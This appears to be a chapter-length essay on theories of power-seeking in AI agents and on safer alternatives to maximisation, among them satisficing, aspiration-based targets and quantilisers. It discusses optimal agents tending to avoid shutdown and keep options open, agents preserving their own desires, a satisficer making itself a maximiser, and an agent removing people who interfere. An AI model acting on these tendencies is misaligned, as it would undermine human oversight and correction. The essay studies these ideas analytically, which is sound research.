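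Researchers studying power have mostly asked what an observer should predict about an agent that knows its own utility function when the observer doesn't. This is easy to confuse with the case where the agent itself doesn't know its utility function, because the arithmetic looks similar. Suppose an agent can choose between outcomes x and y, and can gamble on adding z at some risk of being left with only x. If it doesn't know its own preferences, it accepts any risk below 1/3. Among agents that know their preferences, with utilities drawn as before, a third like x best and are indifferent to the gamble, and a third like y best and refuse it at any risk. Only the remaining third, which like z best, may accept it.

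Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied the observer's question in Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state s as the average, over some distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent does from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can't change, and γ is the discount factor. The fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3. These are the values of menus of one and two options. If the agent can visit the second state but must return at once, the power is between these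 values, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't depend on uniform rewards. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. If we swap the names of some states, the right-hand room offers everything the left one does, and more. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its rewards in the same way makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to states, at least as many favour the right as favour the left. This is what they mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

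The theorems also imply that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to avoid any single state they can't leave, and designers often represent shutdown as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run possibilities open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result for the two-room example from at least half of the reassignments to at least three-quarters. The higher figure holds because there are four places where the agent could stay for ever, and only one of them is shutdown.

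Turner and colleagues list several limits. Their results cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas real systems learn imperfect policies and observe only part of their world. Designers choose reward functions on purpose, so some reassignments of reward are more likely than others. Power is also an average over reward functions, which can favor a different option from a count of how many reward functions prefer each one. If one road is slightly better for 60% of goals and the other is much better for the remaining 40%, an agent that doesn't know its goal takes the second road, but an observer should expect most agents that know their goals to take the first.

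### How much does counting prove?

Turner and colleagues conjecture from these theorems that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense if they care enough about the future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could want power in order to save whales. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

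One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Either we can easily remove the danger by luring agents into Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer but points out that it undermines the original argument, because we could no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states.

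The dilemma is a serious problem for predictions that rest on counting alone. As in the example of the five-minutes-later train, options add value only to the extent that the agent might care about the difference between them. A defender could reply that real-world states differ in more ways that matter than Dreamland's states do. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such a claim.

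Thorstad's remaining point is that an agent maximises the values it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down, even though most ways of reassigning those values among the outcomes would make it stay on. Counting the reassignments predicts an agent's behaviour only if training was about equally likely to produce each of them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are random. The agent, Sia, assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. An observer who doesn't know these numbers treats them as independent, with probabilities symmetric around the same average. In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if only one of them would help her survive or gain wealth.

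With three or more acts, or several decisions in a row, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia is more likely to choose acts that *leave less to chance*. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to lie near the middle, and a middling number is seldom the highest of three. Gallow proves this for desires drawn from a bell curve. In his illustration, the probabilities for three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.
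- She tends to *preserve her desires*. In a simple case, she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and be sure to choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two random numbers and changing them gives her one, so she keeps them two-thirds of the time.
- She favours acts that *allow more choices later*. If she is offered five prizes on successive days and must take one, she lets the first go with a probability of 80%, because any of the other four may be the one she likes best.

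The third bias supports fears about power less than it seems to. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. She is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. A bias towards having choices is therefore not a bias towards staying alive. But the example depends on Sia valuing "safe at once" and "safe after one round" independently of each other. If her random desires concerned only whether she ended up alive, the chance that she would play would be just one half. The results of Gallow's model, like those of Turner's, depend on how finely we divide the outcomes.

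He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. A world without humans might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that a superintelligent machine would by default cause a catastrophe.

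### Power as a partial ranking

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea, and his framework also shows how an agent can prepare for a future goal it knows nothing about. He describes a position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that an agent in it could bring about. He treats the agent's utility function as random, under three broad assumptions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes a utility function's probability, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He compares positions in four ways.

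The simplest is *inclusion*. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, though the agent may be indifferent. Under *interiority*, the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, and a random agent is then practically certain to choose it. Suppose one agent faces three outcomes with equal probabilities, and a second agent can also shift up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The second agent can make whichever outcome it prefers more likely. If the outcomes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, this ability raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept a risk of up to 1/6 of the worst outcome to obtain it. Money and computing power may give an agent roughly this kind of ability.

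Dominance also applies to menus of options. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, it is at least as good under *every* utility function, so an agent waiting to learn its goal can prefer it without any prior. However, an agent can rarely gain options without giving up others. Reserving the flight usually uses money that could have been spent on something else, and then neither position includes all the options of the other.

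To compare more positions, Tarsney allows the names of outcomes to be swapped, as Turner and colleagues do. *Permuted inclusion* requires only that one position offer a relabelled copy of the other's options, plus something more. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with more options, but not always more likely. In his counterexample, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to three outcomes. Going down offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the same lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents that prefer the first outcome to the second go up, and those that prefer the second go down. The additional lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so it doesn't make going down more likely. *Permuted interiority*, where the relabelled copy lies strictly inside the larger set, makes a random agent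 more likely to choose the larger set, though not certain to.

None of these comparisons ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of all random agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions the agent could be in. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

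| Agent's tastes | Strike out one outcome | Triple the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hates one outcome, finds the rest perfect | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Loves one outcome, finds the rest worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Even if we don't know which outcomes an agent loves or hates, we need to know which kind of agent it is before we can say which position gives it more useful power. An agent that expects to learn its tastes later has the same problem. Its choice between the two positions depends on which kind it expects to be, and it can't infer that from being equally ignorant about every outcome.

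The gaps matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every utility function favours such a position, unless the alternative is already very good or the attempt would lose a lot of utility. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many strong competitors, we may be able to predict little from the usefulness of power alone. He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals. He adds that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, when friends order a pizza together and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, they all have power over the choice. But agents with conflicting aims who won't give way will usually have to compete for power.

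### Exploring before the reward is known

Knowledge is often safer to accumulate than resources. A delivery robot can learn the streets before its owner has decided which parcels matter. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues worked out how much a system has to explore to be ready for any reward function, in a setting they called *reward-free exploration*.

The system works in two phases. In the first, it acts in a Markov decision process for a number of episodes, each H steps long, and records what happens without receiving any reward. In the second, someone gives it a reward function, and it has to compute a good policy from its records alone. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes it needs to come within ε of the best possible total reward grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

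S² × A × (a power of H) / ε²

The guarantee covers all reward functions at once, so the owner can change the objective as often as she likes without sending the robot out to explore again. Doubling the number of states multiplies the exploration by about four, and so does halving the permitted error. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the factor S²A/ε². A system that knows its reward function from the start needs only about SA/ε², again ignoring H, so in the worst case preparing for every reward function takes about S times as much exploration as preparing for a single known one.

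Exploring at random can leave some states almost unvisited. In a corridor of 20 doors, for example, each door might have one button that opens it and another that sends the robot back to the start. A robot that presses buttons at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through all 20 in one attempt. The algorithm instead treats each state in turn as a temporary goal and learns policies that reach it about as often as any policy could. It then collects data by following a mix of these policies. It can neglect states that are nearly impossible to reach, because no later policy could gain much reward there.

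After exploring, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its records and uses them in any standard planning method. The theory assumes that the agent can restart after each episode and that exploring does no harm. A travel assistant can read every timetable, for example, but it shouldn't buy a ticket on every airline to compare how they treat passengers. When some actions are costly or irreversible, an agent needs at least a rough idea of what its user will object to before it starts exploring.

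### Policies that are ready in advance

Even with a perfect map, the robot must solve a planning problem whenever the reward changes. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* aims to do this work beforehand too, so the system can act on a new reward function at once. An early method uses *successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017. The designer describes each step with a list of features φ, such as parcels delivered and battery used, and assumes that every reward function will be a weighted sum of them, w·φ. For each policy it has practised, the system stores ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature. Once the weights are known, each policy's value is w·ψ.

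Say that a fast policy delivers 8 parcels and uses 5 units of charge, while a slow one delivers 6 and uses 2. If each parcel earns 1 point and each unit of charge loses 0.5, the fast policy is worth 5.5 and the slow one 5. If each unit loses 1 point instead, they are worth 3 and 4. The system can also combine policies by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any stored policy. If the values are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one, but it may be far from the best possible if no stored policy comes close to doing what the new reward function favours. If the owner turns out to care about noise, which isn't on the list, no choice of weights can express that.

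In 2021, Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed *forward-backward representations*, which learn the features as well. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after action a in state s, and let ρ(s′) be the share of s′ in the training data. The system learns two functions, F and B, each of which returns a short list of numbers, such that

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

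The "forward" function F summarises where an action leads, and the "backward" function B summarises how to get to a state. The list z labels a policy, so the system learns a whole family of policies at once. When a reward function r arrives, it computes one label and follows the corresponding policy:

z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the training data

π(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z)·z

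This works because the value of action a is the sum, over all states, of the expected visits to each state times its reward. By the first formula, that sum equals F(s, a, z)·z. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, which is the standard test for an optimal policy. If the approximation were exact, the method would give an optimal policy for every reward function. In practice, a list of a hundred numbers can't describe every reward function over millions of states, so the system loses fine distinctions, such as which of two neighbouring doors the owner meant.

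Touati and colleagues tested several such methods on simulated robots in 2022. With good training data, forward-backward representations reached 85% of the performance of systems trained separately on each task, without further learning. The successor-feature methods they tried depended heavily on the choice of features.

In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues presented *Meta Motivo*, which extended the approach to a simulated humanoid. After training, a single model could imitate a movement, reach a given pose or maximise a new reward function, and it was competitive with methods trained specifically for each task. Later that year, Yitang Li and colleagues applied forward-backward learning to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. Their system, *BFM-Zero*, handled the same three kinds of task without retraining.

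Practice on a new task can improve a policy prepared in advance. Harshit Sikchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that searching among the labels z for a better policy, over a few dozen practice episodes, raised performance by 10% to 40%. So a robot that has to act at once can start with the prepared policy and refine it as it works.

Meta Motivo prepares for some goals more than others. A humanoid body allows an enormous range of reward functions, most of which would produce movements nobody would request, such as twitching on the floor. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore used recordings of human movement to steer training towards policies that resemble what people do. The recordings contain no rewards, but they act as a prior over the goals people are likely to set.

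## Settling for good enough

An agent that knows its utility function exactly may still be unable to find the best option in time. In one version of the four-plan example, the client says she cares only about speed, but there are forty thousand itineraries and the assistant has ten minutes. The assistant could decide how fast a trip has to be, look at the itineraries one at a time and book the first that is fast enough. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. The standard an option has to meet is the agent's *aspiration level*.

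In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people could carry out the calculations of standard decision theory in complex situations. They would have to foresee every outcome, rank all the outcomes and attach a probability to each. He suggested that they instead divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In a companion paper a year later, he wrote that people and animals adapt well enough to "satisfice" but don't generally optimise.

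Satisficing can save a lot of work. A chess player who only wants a good move doesn't have to evaluate every position. She looks for a position that is clearly won, finds a move that might lead there, and checks whether her opponent has a reply that spoils it. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in a middle game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he tried the method on two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each.

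Dividing offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory seems to leave something out, because someone who would sell a house for $15,000 would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that the seller may have to accept or refuse one offer before he sees the next. His aspiration level can also rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't. A more persistent seller keeps his price and looks for other buyers.

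The same method works for someone with several aims and no rate for trading one against another. In Simon's example, a person comparing two jobs can set an aspiration level for each of salary, climate and prestige. In the four-plan example, suppose the client wants at least 5 for speed and at least 5 for cost. A and B fail, while C and D pass. The assistant needs no common scale, because the same plans would pass if the cost scores and their aspiration level were all multiplied by ten. But the choice between C and D depends on the order of the search. If the assistant looks at D first, it books D, although C dominates it, so a railway could sell more tickets by paying to have D listed first. Raising both aspiration levels to 6 leaves only C, and raising them to 7 leaves no plan.

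### Counting the cost of the search

A defender of maximisation can reply that time and effort are costs, so they belong in the utility function. An agent that includes them will stop searching at the right moment. Suppose the itineraries' utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and looking at each one costs 0.1 points. If the best itinerary so far is worth t, the next has a chance of (10 − t)/10 of being better, and is then better by (10 − t)/2 on average. The assistant should stop when the expected gain from another look no longer exceeds its cost. The two are equal when

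(10 − t)²/20 = 0.1

which gives a t of about 8.6. So the assistant should book the first itinerary worth at least 8.6, which takes about seven looks on average. Looking at all forty thousand would cost 4,000 points.

The optimal search in this example is a satisficing search with a calculated aspiration level. Simon derived a similar rule for the house. The lowest price the seller accepts each day should equal what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day. Suppose he has three days, and each brings one offer of $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages $16,000. His lowest price on the second day should therefore be $16,000, and on the first day about $16,700.

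To calculate these prices, the seller has to know the chances of every offer on every later day, and finding them out takes effort too. He could calculate how much effort this is worth, but that calculation also takes effort, and so on without end. Simon answered that people generally don't know how much effort this takes and have no weights for comparing it with the benefits. A seller without this knowledge starts with a high price and adjusts it as he sees the offers.

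The regress seems less serious when a rough answer is nearly as good as an exact one. If the assistant guesses an aspiration level of 8 or 9, it averages 8.5 points after the deduction for searching, compared with 8.6 at best. Large errors matter more, since with a level of 9.9 it would look at 100 itineraries on average and its average score would fall slightly below zero.

A designer can also do the optimising beforehand, for example by trying several stopping rules on last year's searches. *Resource-rational analysis*, which the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder helped to develop, applies this idea to human thinking. The researcher looks for the mental strategy that gives the best results after a deduction for the time and computation it uses. The person doesn't have to do this optimising, so the regress stops. But the researcher also has to specify the person's limits and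 the size of the deductions, and with enough freedom in choosing them, can make almost any habit look optimal.

An agent may also have to find out how good its options are by trying them. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, study a rule for options that either succeed or fail each time. The agent gives each option the score

number of tries × (share of successes − aspiration level)

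and takes the option with the highest score. Suppose an assistant has sent clients to the park hotel 20 times, and 12 of them liked it, while 2 out of 5 liked the harbour hotel. If the aspiration level is 0.7, the scores are −2 and −1.5. Neither hotel is good enough so far, and the assistant tries the harbour hotel again because it knows less about it. Now suppose that 4 out of 5 liked the harbour hotel and the level is 0.5. The scores are 2 for the park hotel and 1.5 for the harbour hotel, so the assistant stays with the one it knows to be satisfactory.

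Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option's true success rate is above the aspiration level, the agent will eventually always choose such an option. If the level lies between the success rates of the best and second-best options, the agent finds the best one, and they derive a fixed limit on its total loss, however long it continues. Without knowing a level in that range, any good learning method has a total loss that keeps growing slowly. They used approximations to derive the limit and checked them by simulation.

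### Plans that can always be extended

In the cases so far, a best option exists, even if finding it takes too long. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that there is usually no best plan. His example is an office robot that has to copy a document and deliver it to one of two offices. Suppose delivering to the first office is worth 5 and delivering to the second is worth 4. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be worth 7, which beats both. Delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 8, but some longer plan will beat that too. If it is rational to adopt a plan only when no rival has a higher expected value, the robot can never rationally adopt one.

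Pollock argues against forbidding comparisons with plans that have unrelated steps added, because such combinations are sometimes what the agent needs. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck that can safely carry one ton. Carrying both at once is better than moving only one, but it may damage the springs. Making two trips is better still, and that plan combines two separate deliveries.

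An agent could also solve the problem if it were able to compare only plans that cover its whole future, because those plans can't be extended. But an agent that considers just 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations.

Pollock proposes that the agent keep a *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It doesn't try to find the best master plan. It looks for changes that improve the one it has, and makes a change C to the master plan M when

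EV(M with C) − EV(M) > 0

EV is the expected value. A change may add several plans and delete others. If a robot truck finds a cheaper petrol station, it has to drop its old plan when it adopts the new one, or it will drive to both stations. This comparison also accounts for how plans affect each other, because recharging a battery is worth little if another plan will soon replace the battery.

Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. A satisficer rejects anything below its aspiration level and stops once it finds something above it. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, and replaces it whenever it finds a better one. This works well for an assistant with refundable bookings. If a coach ticket is non-refundable, the assistant may be unable to switch to a better plan after buying it, so it still needs a rule for when to stop looking and pay.

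His argument against optimal plans seems too strong in one respect. The longer plan beat the shorter one only because the robot recharged after one delivery and not after the other. If it can recharge after either, recharging adds the same amount to both plans, and the first office is still the better choice. We could therefore compare plans by what they achieve plus the value of the position they leave the agent in. Simon had suggested such a two-part score for long sequences of choices. But in practice an agent can only estimate how good a position is, so it can often tell which of two plans is better without being able to identify the best plan.

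Pollock's proposal helps the courier who can't compare every route. It doesn't help an assistant that doesn't know what its client wants, because Pollock's agent still needs a utility function to calculate expected values.

### When the stated objective may be wrong

Even when the maximum is easy to find, an agent may have reason not to pursue it, because the objective it was given may leave out things people care about. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about work by Jessica Taylor, mentions a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

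Suppose the most profitable strategy is worth 10 if harmless and −100 if it causes a crash, while a modest strategy is safe and worth 6. The modest strategy is better if the chance of a crash is above about 3.6%. An agent that knows this chance can use an ordinary expected utility calculation and needs no new rule. The case for settling for less is strongest when the designer can't list the things the objective leaves out but expects extreme strategies to be the most likely to damage them.

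Satisficing alone gives little protection. An agent whose task is to earn at least £1,000 may choose a strategy that earns £1 billion, since that also meets the aspiration level. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a satisficer able to improve itself can easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximiser.

### Aiming for a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that aims for a target instead of a minimum. It plans in a Markov decision process with no reward function. Instead, each step adds to a total of some measurable quantity, such as parcels delivered, and the agent doesn't assume that more is better. The user specifies which expected totals are acceptable.

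In the simplest case, the agent tracks one quantity and its target is a single number. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve from every state and after every action. It can then achieve any expected total in between by choosing randomly between actions, with suitable probabilities. Suppose the target is 6 and the agent has two actions, which lead to totals of 10 and 0. If it takes the first with probability 0.6, its expected total is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

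When a task has several steps, the agent has to update its target as it goes. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver 6 parcels on average. It can take a short cut to the depot that is open three-quarters of the time. If the short cut is open, the robot can load from 4 to 12 parcels, and if it is closed, the robot delivers nothing. The lowest expected total with the short cut is 0.75 × 4 = 3 and the highest is 0.75 × 12 = 9, so the target of 6 is halfway between them. The robot therefore aims for the halfway point of whatever range it faces next. This is 8 parcels if it reaches the depot and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the required average of 0.75 × 8 = 6. Keeping the same relative position always preserves the average, because each end of an action's range is the average of the corresponding ends in the states that may follow.

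Mixing the highest and lowest extremes would always meet the target on average, but it could be disastrous. A heating system with a target of 20 degrees could heat the house to 40 half the time and let it freeze the other half. Dima and colleagues therefore let the agent choose the action it prefers. If that action can meet the target, the agent may take it. If not, the agent mixes it with another action whose results lie on the other side of the target, giving the preferred action as much probability as possible.

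When several choices meet the target, the agent can use safety rules to pick among them. In the four-plan example, suppose the target is a speed score of 6. The assistant can book A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, or it can book C. Both options average 6, but the mixture has a variance of 24 and C has none, so under a rule that favours predictable results, the assistant books C. Dima and colleagues also suggest favouring actions that stay close to a trusted default policy, or that avoid situations in which a malfunctioning agent could cause great disorder. They advise against maximising these safety scores, because the scores may be imperfect too. Instead, the agent should choose at random, giving actions with better scores a higher probability.

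### Several criteria without weights

The method also works for several quantities. The target is then a region, such as "ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most one euro each". The agent never adds the quantities together, so nobody has to supply weights. The shape of the region determines which trade-offs are acceptable.

With several quantities, the achievable totals form a complicated shape, so the agent approximates it using *reference policies*, one more than the number of quantities. With two quantities, the expected totals of three reference policies are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can aim for any point inside it. At each step, the agent shifts the target region, and shrinks it if necessary, to keep it achievable.

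Dima and colleagues prove that if the target region overlaps the area between the reference policies' expected totals, and the agent's model of the world is correct, the agent's expected totals will lie in the region. If the target is achievable, suitable reference policies exist. The proof covers finite tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, a condition that designers can often meet by including the time in the state. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and the time for each decision in proportion to the number of actions. The search for reference policies has no proven time limit. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in random environments for each number of quantities, d, up to eight. The search took fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, which is fewer than 17 for eight quantities. They published a slightly corrected version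 of the paper in February 2025.

These simulations tested only the search for reference policies, so they don't show whether the agent behaves more safely than a maximiser. The guarantee also covers only averages. If a client wants at least 5 on average for both speed and cost, the assistant can toss a coin between A and B. Both then average 5, but every trip scores 0 on one of them. The client can avoid this by setting targets for the probabilities of events, such as at least a 95% chance of arriving on time and at most a 5% chance of going over budget.

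Learning such policies from experience has proved difficult. An earlier project under Jobst Heitzig, one of the researchers on the planning method, adapted *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agents came close to their targets in simple repeated choices but did poorly in more complex settings. An agent with a target has to learn how much each action is worth, while a maximiser only has to learn which action is best. In one test, agents underestimated the values early in training, so they took the most rewarding actions and overshot their targets. They later learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end. Dima and colleagues are more hopeful, and report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest learning can work.

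Someone also has to choose the target. This is often easier than specifying a utility function, because clients can easily say when they need to arrive and what they can spend. The agent can also calculate whether the target is achievable. But an agent that aims for 6 points when it could get 10 without causing any harm gives up 4 points for no benefit.

A moderate target doesn't guarantee moderate methods either. An agent that must be certain of making a fixed number of paperclips may have reason to remove anyone who could interfere. An agent that only has to meet its target on average has less reason to do this, but the target alone doesn't rule it out. If launching a maximiser produces a total of 10 and doing nothing produces 0, launching it with probability 0.6 meets an average target of 6. Only the additional safety rules can make the agent prefer something milder.

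### Sampling from what people already do

In 2015, Taylor proposed another kind of agent, the *quantiliser*, which limits how far it departs from behaviour that people already trust. It starts from a *base distribution*, the probability of each action under that behaviour, such as how often human staff choose it. The agent ranks the actions by the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from what is left.

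Suppose an agency's human staff book A for 10% of clients, B for 20%, C for 30% and D for 40%. For a client who cares about speed, the order from best to worst is A, C, D, B. With q = 0.2, the top fifth of the distribution contains all of A's 10% and another 10% from C. The assistant therefore books A or C with equal chances and averages 8 points. Copying the staff would average 4.8, and maximising would give 10.

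Because the quantiliser keeps a fraction q of the distribution, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, then whatever the harm consists of,

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

Suppose one trade in 10,000 on a stock market is manipulative and does 1,000 points of harm. An agent that copies trades at random has an expected harm of 0.1. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 10. If manipulation is the most profitable kind of trade, a maximiser always chooses it and does 1,000 points of harm each time. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, or even that manipulation exists, as long as the base distribution seldom leads to harm.

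The designer still has to choose q. A smaller q gives better results by the stated objective but a weaker limit on harm. If only one recorded strategy in a million is as good as the designer hopes, q has to be about a millionth, and the harm could be a million times that of the base distribution. Quantilising works best when fairly common strategies are much better than average. If the only better strategies are very rare, copying people may be wiser.

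The limit also weakens if the agent applies the rule separately at every step. With q = 0.1, each action can become ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans. The base distribution also has to reflect the conditions in which the agent will work. Selling a few shares is harmless when one trader does it, but may not be when a million copies of the same program do it at once.

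A quantiliser is less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser. If the staff it learned from would build one once in a billion decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million. This protection depends on the job, and would be much weaker for a quantiliser that learned from software engineers who write optimisers every day.

Developers of language models use a closely related method, *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n answers, and a separate reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the n, so it becomes at most n times as likely as before. Expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the original model, the same limit as for a quantiliser with q = 1/n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that when the reward model is imperfect, a large n can make the answers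 worse, because the method increasingly selects answers that the reward model overrates. They propose a more pessimistic way of sampling and prove that its results don't get worse as n grows.
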